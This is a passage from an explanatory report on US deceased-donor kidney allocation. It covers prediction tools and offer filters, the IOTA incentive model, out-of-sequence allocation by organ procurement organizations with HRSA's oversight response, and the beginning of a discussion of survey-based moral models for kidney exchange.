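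The most important comparison for the patient is between life with the offered kidney and life on the waiting list. White and colleagues reviewed ten free online calculators, five of which addressed a specific choice. One, the KDPI-EPTS survival benefit estimator, uses donor and candidate characteristics to predict the candidate's chance of being alive in five years if they accept the kidney and if they stay on the list. A British tool from NHS Blood and Transplant shows possible outcomes from the time of listing, including the wait, death on the list, survival and failure of the transplant.

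Segev's group has also used a random forest to build a survival-benefit tool. According to Koivu and colleagues, the group found that even older and sicker patients gained substantially from kidneys that many hospitals consider marginal. If that is right, doctors trying to protect these patients are refusing some kidneys that would have helped them.

These predictions are harder to verify than a forecast of acceptance because nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with and without the kidney. Analysts have to compare recipients with people who stayed on the list, and doctors choose fitter patients for surgery in ways the registry may not record. If the model does not account for those differences, it will overestimate how much a transplant improves survival. The doctor who takes the call about a kidney may also know things about the patient that the model does not include.

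The calculators are open to anyone. White and colleagues measured how easy they were to use, but not how accurate they were or how often doctors consulted them. The median usability score was 71 percent, with the survival benefit estimator at 73 percent and the British tool at 62 percent. The researchers also assessed six decision aids for patients. None met the international certification standard, and only one gave patients clear enough steps to act on.

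### Predicting the next offer

A doctor who declines a kidney is counting on a better offer, and until recently US doctors had to guess how long that would take. UNOS's *Available now* (2023) reports that on January 18, 2023, a forecast for adult kidney candidates became available in DonorNet Mobile, the app on which programs view offers. It gives the time within which 50 percent and 90 percent of similar patients would receive an offer of a kidney with a KDPI below 30 or below 50. It also estimates the candidate's risk of dying in the meantime.

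Suppose Walter, the hypothetical 62-year-old with nine years on dialysis, is offered a kidney with a KDPI of 70. The screen might show that half of similar patients are offered a kidney with a KDPI below 50 within eight months, and 90 percent within two years. But half of those patients wait longer than eight months, and the next kidney may have problems that KDPI does not measure, so his surgeon should not count on a better kidney by then.

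UNOS's *Predictive analytics* says the tool uses two statistical models, which researchers update regularly, but does not report how often the forecasts are correct. In UNOS's *Predicting the future to help patients today*, Jacob Mansy, a physician assistant in southern California, describes a high-risk patient who was offered a kidney from the other side of the country. Mansy's team hesitated, then accepted, partly because the forecast suggested that declining could add six months to a year or more to the patient's wait.

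*A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* (Zhang, Torkel and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian tool that forecasts a patient's next four kidney offers. The user enters facts about the patient and the current donor. The software replays past allocation to generate the later offers and uses a Cox model to estimate the chance that each kidney would still work after ten years. In one example, a 45-year-old with antibodies against more than 88 percent of donors is offered a kidney from a 70-year-old. The tool estimates a 54 percent chance that this kidney would last ten years and forecasts a better one in about a month.

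A month seems optimistic for someone who can accept so few donors. The tool also relies on data from transplants between 2006 and 2017, before Australia changed its allocation rules in May 2020. Zhang and colleagues say it still needs formal validation. Such a confident forecast could lead a patient to refuse a kidney when another would not come soon.

Even with an accurate forecast, a surgeon may not know what the patient prefers. *Transplant Trial Watch* describes a survey in which Mehrotra and colleagues gave 605 patients hypothetical offers. The average patient would accept a kidney expected to last 6.5 years rather than wait two more years for one expected to last 11. Younger patients and those not yet on dialysis were more willing to wait. A surgeon who declines a kidney to wait for a longer-lasting one may therefore be acting against the patient's wishes.

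### Filters that decline in advance

An offer filter is a standing instruction to decline certain kidneys. For example, a hospital might exclude kidneys from donors over 70 that have already spent 12 hours on ice. The computer then skips that hospital's patients without contacting anyone. In 2022, filter settings accounted for 29 percent of refusals in Mohan and colleagues' data.

The OPTN first tested recommended filters in a pilot. *Centers Avoided 67% of Kidney Offers* (2021) describes the pilot's second phase, in which 40 hospitals took part between August and December 2020. Software examined each hospital's answers to offers from 2018 and 2019 and used decision trees to find combinations of donor characteristics that the hospital turned down. Participants avoided 67 percent of offers.

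All kidney programs gained access to filters in January 2022. By April 2023, 128 programs had switched on at least one, according to UNOS, and their filters had removed an average of 48.9 percent of offers, about 11.2 million in total. In June 2023, the OPTN's board voted to turn filters on automatically for every adult kidney program, while letting programs change them or opt out.

Filters are by far the most consequential of these tools because they remove kidneys automatically. They don't require a forecast of how a patient would do. Their accuracy depends on whether the hospital would have declined the kidneys they remove, which it can check only in part, by looking at which of those kidneys other programs transplanted.

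### Do the tools change what doctors do?

A prediction can be accurate but not useful, for example if doctors already know the information. In *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance*, McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues (2023) tested how predictions affect decisions by showing 53 transplant professionals simulated offers and varying the information on the screen. Participants who saw forecasts of the time to a better offer and the risk of death agreed with one another more and felt more confident. Participants decided faster when they saw a graph of the patient's risk of death after accepting or declining, but the graph did not change their decisions.

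The best evidence from real offers comes from a 2022 pilot of the UNOS forecast at 15 transplant programs. The programs' acceptance rate on offers viewed in the app rose from 16.8 to 19.7 percent. UNOS says a risk-adjusted comparison with matched programs also found that the tool increased acceptance.

This is encouraging, but UNOS helped to develop the tool, and the programs in a pilot may be the ones most eager to accept more kidneys. The acceptance rate can also rise without any additional transplants. Offer filters came into general use in the same year, and a program that filters out offers it would have declined anyway will accept a larger share of the rest. The matched comparison accounts for this only if both groups used filters to the same extent.

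Filters have clearly reduced the number of offers that staff must read, and UNOS reports that hospitals find they help with morale and with keeping staff. It is less clear whether they have led to more transplants. The national non-use rate continued to rise, from nearly 27 percent in 2022 to 29.3 percent in 2024, after both tools had become widely available. It might have risen further without them.

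No randomized trial appears to have tested whether any of these tools helps more patients get a transplant or helps patients live longer. Such a trial is feasible because a hospital could display the forecast for some offers and not for others, but it would have to run for years to detect a difference in survival.

Discussion among clinicians may influence these decisions as much as software does. *Enhancing Kidney Allograft Decision Making* (Mansy, Case and colleagues) describes clinicians who judged simulated offers, debated their criteria, and then judged the offers again. They accepted about 27 percent more offers the second time. This too was a simulation, at one center, but it suggests that clinicians refuse some kidneys out of habits they have never compared with their colleagues'.

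### When software learns from past refusals

A model trained on a hospital's past decisions on kidney offers treats those decisions as correct. Suppose a hospital declined every kidney from donors over 65 in 2018 and 2019 because it had only one surgeon on call. The software detects this pattern and recommends a filter to block offers from donors over 65. The hospital later hires a second surgeon and could manage these kidneys, but the filter now blocks those offers. Its record still contains no acceptances above 65, so the software recommends the same filter when it next analyzes the data. A patient listed there will not be offered an older kidney that might suit them well.

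Old data can reflect medical judgments that no longer hold. *Implementation of Novel Machine-Learning Techniques to Tailor Donornet® Organ Offers* describes models that one hospital trained on about 45,000 offers it received between 2003 and 2017. Until effective drugs arrived in 2014, doctors had good reason to refuse kidneys infected with hepatitis C, and a model trained on offers from those years could keep predicting refusals that no longer made sense.

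Supporters of filters reply that the hospital would have declined these kidneys anyway, and that automatic refusal gets them to a willing hospital sooner. This is a good answer to concerns about wasted kidneys, but a weaker one for patients at the cautious hospital, who had some chance of getting one while a doctor was still reviewing each offer. UNOS also points out that hospitals can use the tool to see which of the kidneys they filtered out were transplanted elsewhere, and revise their settings. This feedback addresses the problem only if someone at the hospital reads it and acts on it. That matters more when filters are on by default, because busy programs will probably leave many of them unchanged.

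A better safeguard is to train software on patients' outcomes instead of doctors' decisions. But outcomes exist only for transplanted kidneys, so the software would have the least data on the kinds of kidneys that hospitals refuse most often.

### When a doctor defers to a number

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a kidney might have a KDPI of 88, mainly because the donor was old and died of a stroke, even though the creatinine is normal and the biopsy is good. KDPI does not include the biopsy, so a doctor who weighs all the evidence might accept the kidney, while a tired doctor with 16 other offers that day might decline it on the score alone. The disputed "labelling effect" of a high KDPI would be automation bias on a national scale.

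Researchers have come closest to measuring such an effect by studying biopsies. In a simulation that UNOS describes, the odds that participants would accept a kidney were three to four times as high when the biopsy results were better. Darren Stewart, one of the researchers, suspected that biopsy results influence doctors more than the link between those results and patients' outcomes justifies. A single prominent score from an algorithm could influence them in the same way.

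The forecasts in McCulloh and colleagues' study made professionals agree more, which is an improvement if the forecasts are right but a shared mistake if they are wrong. Describing the same risk of death as a loss instead of a gain also increased agreement and confidence, although it added no information. However, the mortality graph did not change decisions, so participants did not simply follow everything they were shown. Researchers do not seem to have tested how many doctors would follow a wrong forecast about a kidney offer.

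The main reply to the worry about deference is that unaided judgment is not very reliable either, since doctors gave different answers to identical offers. A forecast of the next offer also gives doctors information they cannot get from experience, because no doctor sees enough similar patients. These are good reasons to provide forecasts but weaker reasons to trust a particular number, especially if its accuracy is unpublished, and the doctor who makes the decision still has to explain it.

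### Paying hospitals to transplant more

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance program Medicare, has tried to change hospitals' incentives rather than the information they receive. Its six-year Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model began on July 1, 2025. CMS selected half of the country's donation areas and required the eligible kidney transplant hospitals there to participate. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes 6-year kidney transplant model with concessions to hospital lobby* (2024) reports that this requirement covered 103 hospitals.

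Each hospital receives a score out of 100 every year. According to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the score has three parts:

- the number of transplants compared with a target, which CMS bases on the hospital's own past volume and national growth
- the hospital's acceptance of offers compared with SRTR's estimate of what would be expected
- the share of transplanted kidneys that are still working

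For a score above 60, CMS pays the hospital up to $15,000 for each Medicare transplant:

Payment = (score − 60) ÷ 40 × $15,000 × number of Medicare transplants

A hospital with a score of 80 and 50 Medicare transplants would receive $375,000. Scores from 40 to 60 bring neither a payment nor a penalty. A hospital that scores below 40 owes up to $2,000 per transplant, calculated in the same way, so the same hospital would owe $25,000 with a score of 30. CMS did not charge penalties in the first year.

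The danger is that a hospital will accept a kidney because the hospital needs another transplant rather than because the patient needs that kidney. The survival measure is meant to prevent this, but it is worth at most 20 of the 100 points, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update*. Giving survival too much weight would bring back the opposite problem, since hospitals can most safely protect their survival rates by refusing doubtful kidneys and sick patients. CMS revised the measure in June 2026 to adjust for donor and recipient characteristics, so hospitals should lose fewer points for taking on harder cases.

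A subtler weakness of the acceptance measure is that SRTR estimates expected acceptances from what hospitals across the country have done. A hospital can therefore look good by being somewhat less cautious than the others, even if all of them refuse too many kidneys.

Hospitals in the other half of the country will serve as the comparison group, so IOTA should eventually provide better evidence on acceptance than any of the software has. The first year in which hospitals can owe penalties began on July 1, 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect.

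### What patients learn about declined offers

US transplant programs have no general duty to discuss offers with their patients. In 2024, CMS proposed that IOTA hospitals tell Medicare patients every month how many kidneys the hospital had declined for them, and why. CMS dropped the idea after hospitals objected to the workload. In December 2025, it proposed a notice every six months, starting in July 2027, for patients who had waited at least three years. The notice would also have listed how many of the declined kidneys went to other patients.

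CMS abandoned that version too. In CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), it explains that many commenters supported openness but opposed the requirement. They said that staff would have to assemble the data by hand from several sources, and that long lists of technical refusals could confuse or distress patients and damage their trust. (The rule's opening summary still lists these notices among the things CMS may monitor, but the requirement itself was not adopted.)

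Most patients seem to want information about their kidney offers. CMS cites a survey of 755 patients in which 64 percent wanted reports on their offers and 87 percent thought hospitals should have to tell candidates about them. Of the kidney specialists surveyed, 73 percent agreed that patients should get the information. In a smaller study at the University of Michigan, patients saw a card summarizing six months of offers, and nearly all thought it important to be involved in these decisions. But only 17 of the 60 patients selected completed that survey, and they may have been the most interested. The National Kidney Foundation (NKF) argues that knowing about declined offers helps patients share in decisions about their care.

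A different design could address the objection about workload. The OPTN already holds the records of offers and refusals, and several commenters suggested that it produce the reports centrally or let patients look them up. The objection about distress deserves more weight, because a patient who reads that a hospital declined 25 kidneys may not know that most were unsuitable. But that patient might also want to ask why, or move to another hospital, and cannot do either without knowing about the refusals.

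CMS did keep a requirement to discuss acceptance criteria. At least every six months, IOTA hospitals must review with each Medicare patient on their list which kinds of kidney the patient would accept, unless the patient declines. One commenter argued that this would take too much staff time, and another that it could mislead patients because a kidney's suitability depends on so many factors. CMS replied that patients' health and preferences change while they wait. If one of these patients becomes inactive and so cannot receive offers, the 2026 rule also requires the hospital to tell the patient within ten days and explain how to become active again.

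## When coordinators depart from the ranked list

When hospital after hospital declines a kidney, a coordinator at the OPO may stop working down the match run and call a hospital that is likely to accept it. This is called allocation out of sequence, a term HRSA's *Staying Compliant* uses for offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in an order that departs from the match run and that OPTN policy does not allow. The practice was rare for kidneys in 2020, but by 2024 it accounted for more than a fifth of deceased-donor kidney transplants. In early 2025, federal officials described possible violations of the allocation rules across the country.

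### How an OPO bypasses the match run

According to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026), an OPO that departs from the match run offers the kidney to a hospital it considers more willing to use it. That hospital may give the kidney to any of its own patients, whatever their rank. The hospitals the OPO skipped may never learn that a kidney was available.

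Suppose Walter, the hypothetical 62-year-old with nine years on dialysis, is 60th on a match run. Hospitals decline the kidney for the first 28 candidates. It is two in the morning and the kidney has been on ice for ten hours, so the coordinator calls a hospital in another state, which takes it for a patient ranked 462nd. The OPO has passed over 433 people, including Walter. His surgeon might well have declined the kidney too, but never had the chance to decide. (Positions 28 and 462 are medians from Yu and colleagues' study, for kidneys whose pair had gone to a patient in the normal order.)

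OPOs defend the practice as a way to save kidneys that are deteriorating while hospitals refuse them. AOPO, their association, calls it "rescue pathway allocation" and argues that hospitals have incentives to avoid organs from older or sicker donors. The ranking can also fail to reflect damage that a biopsy finds in a young donor's kidney. The kidney's KDPI stays low, so the first offers still go to candidates with a long life expectancy, whose doctors have the most reason to wait for a better one.

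Each OPO sets its own criteria for when a kidney is at high enough risk of going unused to justify leaving the list. Cheng, Melcher and colleagues (2026), who built models to estimate that risk as allocation proceeds, note that OPOs do this without common standards or oversight.

The federal Final Rule has an exception for organs that would otherwise go to waste, but HRSA (2025) reads it narrowly. If a hospital has received a kidney and the intended recipient cannot use it, the hospital may transplant it into another suitable patient, but HRSA says the clause gives OPOs no authority to skip anyone. Not everyone had understood the law this way. *Health Equity*, a summary by the health care law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, calls the departures "permissible".

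### What the records capture

When an OPO skips candidates, its staff enter a bypass code for each one. Code 861 is for operational reasons, 862 for the donor's medical urgency, and 863 for attempts at expedited placement, the faster route for kidneys that are likely to go unused. For kidneys transplanted from 2020 through 2024, Yu and colleagues found nearly 13.8 million entries with code 863. The same candidate can account for many of these entries, and most of the skipped offers would probably have been refused.

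Code 799 means "other, specify", and staff type in the reason. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* searched these free-text entries for clear descriptions of a departure from the ranked list. It found 122 such transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12 percent of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. Five OPOs accounted for 66 percent of the miscoded cases that year. A count based only on the standard codes would therefore understate departures, especially at a few OPOs.

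Staff sometimes use code 799 for reasons other than a departure from the ranked list. According to the OPTN, they also enter it when they run a second match and want to pass over candidates whose hospitals have already refused the kidney. Someone has to read the typed reasons to tell the difference, and these have become more common. In a May 13 letter, HRSA (2025) reported that "other, specify" codes appeared in about 10 percent of match runs at the beginning of 2021 and more than 30 percent a year later.

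Other gaps in the data are harder to fill. OPOs have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so its time stamps don't reliably show how urgent the situation was around the time of recovery. Staff sometimes make offers by phone or text message, outside the system that the OPTN can audit. In a practice known as ranked open offers, hospitals enter ordinary refusals where one would expect bypass codes, so researchers cannot identify these departures.

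Even a hospital that studies its own recipients may be unable to determine why their kidneys were allocated out of sequence. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) examined such transplants at the University of Wisconsin but had no standardized data on the reasons.

### From a rare exception to more than one kidney in five

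A national study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in July 2025, as summarized by Hooper Lundy & Bookman, counted 342 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 and 2,927 in 2023, a rise from about 2 to 16 percent of all deceased-donor kidney transplants. Yu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, counted 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent.

The two studies' counts differ even for the same year, so comparing 2,927 with 4,595 overstates one year's growth. The table uses only Yu and colleagues' figures, which show a 32 percent rise from 2023 to 2024. The last three columns cover donors with one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence.

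| Year | All out-of-sequence kidneys | Kidneys whose pair went in sequence | Median position at departure | Median hospitals offered the kidney first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 | 10 |

Jesse Schold, a co-author of the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, links the growth to pressure on OPOs. He told Glasgow (2025), in *Designing a Better Allocation System for 'Out of Sequence' Deceased Donor Organs*, that CMS now judges OPOs by how many donors they find and how many organs they place, and can shut down those that do badly. An OPO with a poor record has a strong reason to recover doubtful kidneys and place them quickly. The 2021 distance rule also made placement more complicated. Both changes came at about the same time, so national figures cannot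 show how much each contributed.

National pressures also do not explain why OPOs behave so differently. Patel, Segev and colleagues found in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* that the share of kidneys placed out of sequence in 2022 and 2023 ranged from zero at some OPOs to 43 percent at others, so a patient's chance of being skipped depended heavily on which organization had recovered the kidney.

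### Comparing two kidneys from one donor

Yu and colleagues started with 92,258 transplanted kidneys and kept those from donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence. This left 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors. OPOs had placed 11,289 of these kidneys out of sequence. The other 4,313 went to patients in the normal order, but came from donors whose other kidney was placed out of sequence.

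These 4,313 pairs are the most informative part of the study because a donor's two kidneys have the same age, medical history and KDPI. If poor quality had forced the OPO to abandon the list, a hospital near the top probably would not have accepted the other kidney. Yet the kidneys placed in sequence went to patients at a median position of 9, while the others went to patients at a median position of 462.

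The fall in the point of departure from position 393 to 28 exaggerates the change. The 2020 figure comes from only 97 kidneys, and most of the drop had occurred by 2021, the year the distance rule changed. Positions also count patients rather than the hospitals that judge the kidney. The median number of hospitals that received an offer before the departure fell only from 14 to 10. The new circles probably mixed more hospitals into the top of each list, so 28 patients came to represent almost as many hospitals as 393 once had.

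Offers to 28 patients at ten hospitals are a fairer test of a kidney than the number of patients suggests, but they do not prove that the kidney was hard to place. Researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place only after it has passed position 100 on the list. When OPOs departed from the list before that point, hospitals' earlier refusals more often concerned the patient, such as a positive crossmatch (a blood test showing antibodies against the donor) or an illness that ruled out surgery. Such a refusal is weak evidence of whether the next patient could use the kidney.

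Yu and colleagues also looked at where the second kidney went. An OPO that needed to find a willing hospital could have started with the one that had just accepted the first kidney, but in 2024 only 14.8 percent of second kidneys went there. Over the whole period, second kidneys that went to a different hospital traveled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same one.

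The paper concludes that sending the second kidney elsewhere added both distance and cold time, contrary to the efficiency argument. Its figures support the claim about distance better than the claim about time. Second kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours on ice when sent to a different hospital and 23.7 when sent to the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that has accepted one doubtful kidney may also be reluctant to take the same risk twice, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

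Pairing cannot account for an injury or an unusual blood vessel in one kidney, which the national data do not record. Such differences may have mattered, since 58 percent of the kidneys placed out of sequence in these pairs were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are harder to implant. The share would have been close to half if the side had been irrelevant.

A more serious limit for the debate over rescue is that the study includes only transplanted kidneys. If surgeons transplanted one of a donor's kidneys but hospitals refused the other until it was unusable, the study leaves out the pair. The comparison can cast doubt on the claim that poor donor quality made a departure necessary, but it cannot show how many of the 4,313 kidneys would have gone unused if the OPO had kept to the list.

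### Do departures save kidneys?

If every hospital further down the list would have refused a kidney until it was too late to transplant, skipping their patients does them no harm and gives someone else a transplant. That person also leaves the waiting list, which slightly helps everyone still on it. But if a hospital at position 60 would have accepted the kidney, the OPO has given one patient's transplant to another. The moral case for discretion therefore depends on predicting whether those hospitals would have refused each kidney, and nobody can check that prediction after the OPO has acted on it.

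Some of the evidence fits the defense. Patel and colleagues found that a third of out-of-sequence kidneys had already been refused at least 100 times. According to He and colleagues, OPOs placed 29.6 percent of the transplanted kidneys with a KDPI above 85 out of sequence in the year to October 2024, but only 8.0 percent of those with a KDPI of 20 or below. The OPTN's operations committee cites research showing that the OPOs that depart from the list most often also handle more high-KDPI kidneys and more cases of donation after circulatory death.

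OPOs nevertheless skip patients when placing many kidneys that are not obviously at risk of going unused. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that 41 percent of departures from 2020 to 2023 involved kidneys with a KDPI below 50. Some of those kidneys may have had damage that KDPI does not capture, but probably not most of them.

A direct test is whether non-use falls when OPOs depart from the list more often. In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, the OPOs whose departures increased most between 2020 and 2023 did not differ from the others in how much their non-use changed. Nationally, the share of kidneys left unused rose by 6.8 percent over the same years, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman (the OPTN's annual data suggest that this means percentage points).

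Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, cites the study as evidence that following the rules will not cause more kidneys to go unused. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because an OPO whose donors are becoming older and sicker will probably skip more patients and also have more kidneys go unused, which could hide a real benefit from skipping. But skipping has grown roughly tenfold, so its defenders should be able to point to some measurable gain, and the national data do not show one. DPC (2025), a group led by dialysis and transplant patients, asked HRSA to investigate this question.

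Out-of-sequence transplants do not seem to have harmed recipients. In Yu and colleagues' pairs, the adjusted risk of death after an out-of-sequence transplant was 0.84 times that after an in-sequence one (95 percent confidence interval, 0.70 to 1.02), and the risk of graft failure was 0.87 times as high (0.70 to 1.08). Neither difference was statistically significant. The out-of-sequence kidneys did as well as the in-sequence ones despite almost five more hours on ice. This is reassuring about using them, but it does not establish that they would otherwise have been discarded.

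### Who receives the kidneys

| Recipients of kidneys from the same donors | Out of sequence | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 60 | 57 |
| Male | 66.1% | 56.9% |
| White | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Black | 32.4% | 40.3% |
| Asian | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Private insurance | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| College degree | 29.9% | 25.5% |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 17.1% | 10.2% |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started | 2.7 | 4.7 |

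The *JAMA Internal Medicine* study also found that recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys tended to be older, to have private insurance and to have avoided dialysis. The findings on race are less consistent. Glasgow reports that recipients in that study were more often of a race other than white, while Hooper Lundy & Bookman says they were more often Hispanic. In Yu and colleagues' pairs, out-of-sequence allocation favored white and Asian patients and disadvantaged Black patients, with no significant difference for Hispanic patients. Only Yu and colleagues compared recipients of kidneys from the same donors, which may explain the inconsistency.

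Not all of these differences indicate favoritism. The match run ranks most patients by waiting time, which includes time on dialysis, so patients near the top are likely to have spent longer on dialysis than someone at position 462. Even an impartial rescue system would therefore send kidneys to patients who had waited less. This may also explain some of the differences in race and insurance, because patients who join the list before starting dialysis often have better access to care. Whether or not favoritism is involved, the patients whom the OPO skips lose some of the priority they received for their longer time on dialysis.

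The hospital also chooses the recipient, and it may have good reasons to prefer someone who can arrive within the hour and recover easily from a difficult operation. Schold is concerned that no published policy governs the choice, which leaves room for individual bias and for what he calls "the vagaries of individual relationships".

Some evidence suggests that relationships between OPOs and hospitals may affect where out-of-sequence kidneys go. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that a small number of hospitals account for a third of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, an HCPLive interview, Yu (2026) said that certain OPOs and hospitals often work together even when they are far apart. HRSA's directive mentions a case in which members of the OPTN's standards committee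 worried about "organ diversion" because an OPO was sending many organs out of sequence to a local hospital that had business ties with the OPO's chief executive.

That case is alarming, but a concentration of kidneys at a few hospitals can also have an innocent explanation. Many programs never transplant the riskiest kidneys, so a coordinator in a hurry will keep calling the few that do. An outsider cannot tell whether a coordinator called those programs because they were likely to accept the kidney or because he had friends there, unless he recorded his reason for each departure from the list.

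Secrecy does harm even when a departure is justified. A hospital that does not know it was skipped cannot object, correct the OPO's impression that it is too cautious, or tell its patient. Schold also warns that a few troubling stories could make people less willing to donate. Joel Adler, a surgeon and one of Yu's co-authors, told HCPLive there is "very little debate" that the system needs some kind of rescue pathway. People disagree mainly about whether OPOs should be able to improvise one.

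### HRSA's directive

In August 2024, after a complaint, HRSA (2024) asked the OPTN for its records on the case and noted that out-of-sequence allocation went well beyond a single event. The OPTN (2024) replied the next month that it had known about the practice and that departures from the list were sometimes necessary to get an organ transplanted.

HRSA was not satisfied. On February 21, 2025, it wrote that the data showed "potentially widespread non-compliance" and gave the OPTN until March 31 to do four things:

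- propose a plan to fix its policies and definitions, including an audit of the "other, specify" codes and a ban on "batched" offers
- propose a plan to make OPOs and hospitals comply with the rules
- publish the details and results of local experiments with expedited placement
- propose a tool to show how often patients lose access to organs because of departures

The directive also requires an OPO to offer a kidney to an individual patient, not to a hospital. This prohibits the central feature of the practice, in which a hospital receives the kidney first and then chooses who gets it.

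The OPTN submitted its plan on time, but revising the codes alone would take 14 to 19 months. The OPTN's operations committee also objected that the tasks would not solve the whole problem. It said OPOs were skipping patients because the allocation system could not cope with increasingly complex donors, while CMS was urging OPOs to pursue those donors.

In May HRSA gave the OPTN two weeks to define a departure in measurable terms. It suggested starting from published research, which counts a kidney as out of sequence if a bypass code, or free text such as "expedited" or "open offer", appears on the match run before the acceptance. After reviewing the OPTN's proposal, HRSA (2025) warned that practice would probably change in response to enforcement and asked the OPTN to watch for departures the definition missed.

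### The compliance plan

Lynch, who headed HRSA's transplant branch, responded to the OPTN's plan on July 10, 2025. He denied that OPOs faced conflicting orders, pointing out that CMS requires them to follow OPTN rules. The OPTN had wanted a threshold above which use of code 799 would trigger a review, but Lynch replied that there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance".

Lynch conceded that there were too many departures to examine one by one, and HRSA told the standards committee to look for patterns at each OPO instead and warn those with the most departures. HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* later announced the end of monthly case reviews, which had not led to "meaningful OPTN action". A public dashboard and a compliance report on each OPO replaced them.

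This is probably a better use of the committee's time, but it does less for the person at position 60. A hospital can still get an individual case reviewed by complaining that an OPO skipped its patient, but skipped hospitals often do not know it happened. The February directive had asked the OPTN to record, for each patient, how many refusals were really departures from the list. HRSA's dashboard tracks OPOs and hospitals, so a patient can learn how often an OPO skips people but not whether that patient was skipped.

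HRSA also removed an ethics paper from the plan. The OPTN's ethics committee had finished analyzing departures in terms of utility, equity and autonomy, and wanted public comments before other committees rewrote the rules. Lynch said HRSA had already given its views on the paper through another channel. Leaving the paper out saved months, but it meant officials were designing the rules before the public had debated when, if ever, an OPO may skip a patient.

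The dashboard's first figures appeared that summer. The Becker's Hospital Review article *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that 15.2 percent of allocations of kidneys and five other organs combined were out of sequence in June 2025, compared with 19 percent of deceased-donor transplants in 2024.

### A definition of an offer and a formal expedited pathway

OPTN policy had never defined an "offer", which made it hard to prove that an OPO had failed to make one. On April 16, 2026, the OPTN board heard that a working group had written a standard definition (OPTN, 2026). It requires an electronic record of every offer, which should capture those made by phone call or text message. The records should also cover organs that were never transplanted, which earlier data did not track consistently. Researchers need those cases to find out whether departing from the list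 saves kidneys that would otherwise go unused.

The group had also drafted criteria for kidneys that may need an expedited pathway because of clinical or logistical problems. This reversed the order Lynch had set the previous July, when he told the OPTN to hold off on expedited placement until it could show how a new pathway would work once OPOs were following the existing rules. Several parts of the program were still in development or on hold in April, some because they depended on new computer systems.

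A published pathway would address much of the criticism if it fixed in advance when a kidney qualifies and who gets the next offer. Britain's fast track does both, but it also lets the hospital that gets the kidney choose the patient, which appears to be illegal in the US under HRSA's reading of the law. Giorgakis and colleagues would write the exception into the ranking itself by offering older kidneys first to older patients nearby.

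An official pathway will also change what the reported departure rate measures, because skipping patients to place a kidney that qualifies for the new route will no longer count as a departure. The rate could then fall sharply even if OPOs skipped the same people as before, so anyone judging the reform should count the skipped patients under both routes.

The board heard in April that departures had declined since 2025, but the meeting summary gives no figures. He and colleagues found that the share of transplanted kidneys placed out of sequence fell from 20.2 percent in the year to October 2024 to 16.8 percent in the year to October 2025. One of the three researchers sits on the OPTN's board, though the paper is independent of it.

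Over the same period, the share of adult donors' kidneys that hospitals used rose from 69.7 to 72.0 percent. If departures had kept many kidneys from going unused, that share would probably have fallen as departures declined. Other changes complicate the comparison, because the KDPI formula changed at the start of the second year, in July 2025 CMS began paying hospitals to transplant more kidneys, and OPOs recovered fewer kidneys overall.

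The decline was also limited to kidneys with a KDPI of 85 or below. Above 85, the departure rate rose slightly, from 29.6 to 30.7 percent. OPOs seem to have cut back mainly on the departures that were hardest to justify. It is therefore hard to predict from these figures what would happen to the weakest kidneys if OPOs also had to follow the match run for them.

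## Modeling human moral judgments about who should get a kidney

When an OPO departs from the match run, a coordinator and a hospital decide who gets the kidney. Otherwise, the order of offers follows priorities that a committee set. Some computer scientists and philosophers have instead looked for guidance in the moral judgments of ordinary people. They ask people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, and repeat the question with many other pairs. They then fit a statistical model to the answers and propose using it to guide decisions about patients who were not in the survey.

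No national kidney system is known to rank patients this way. The American, British, Eurotransplant and French rankings all follow rules that committees or agencies wrote, though these bodies sometimes consult the public, as the OPTN did in its 2021 values exercise. The research tests an assumption behind any such survey, that people have settled views on these trade-offs and reveal them in their answers.

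### Breaking ties in exchanges among living donors

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) developed the whole method, from the first survey to a simulated exchange of kidneys from living donors. In a kidney exchange, each patient has a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is incompatible. Software searches the pool of these pairs for swaps in which each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient. Surgeons perform all the operations in a swap at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney.

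The software usually finds the combination of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several combinations may tie. Suppose one pair has a type A patient and a type B donor, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not both. Either swap gives two transplants, and standard software picks one arbitrarily.

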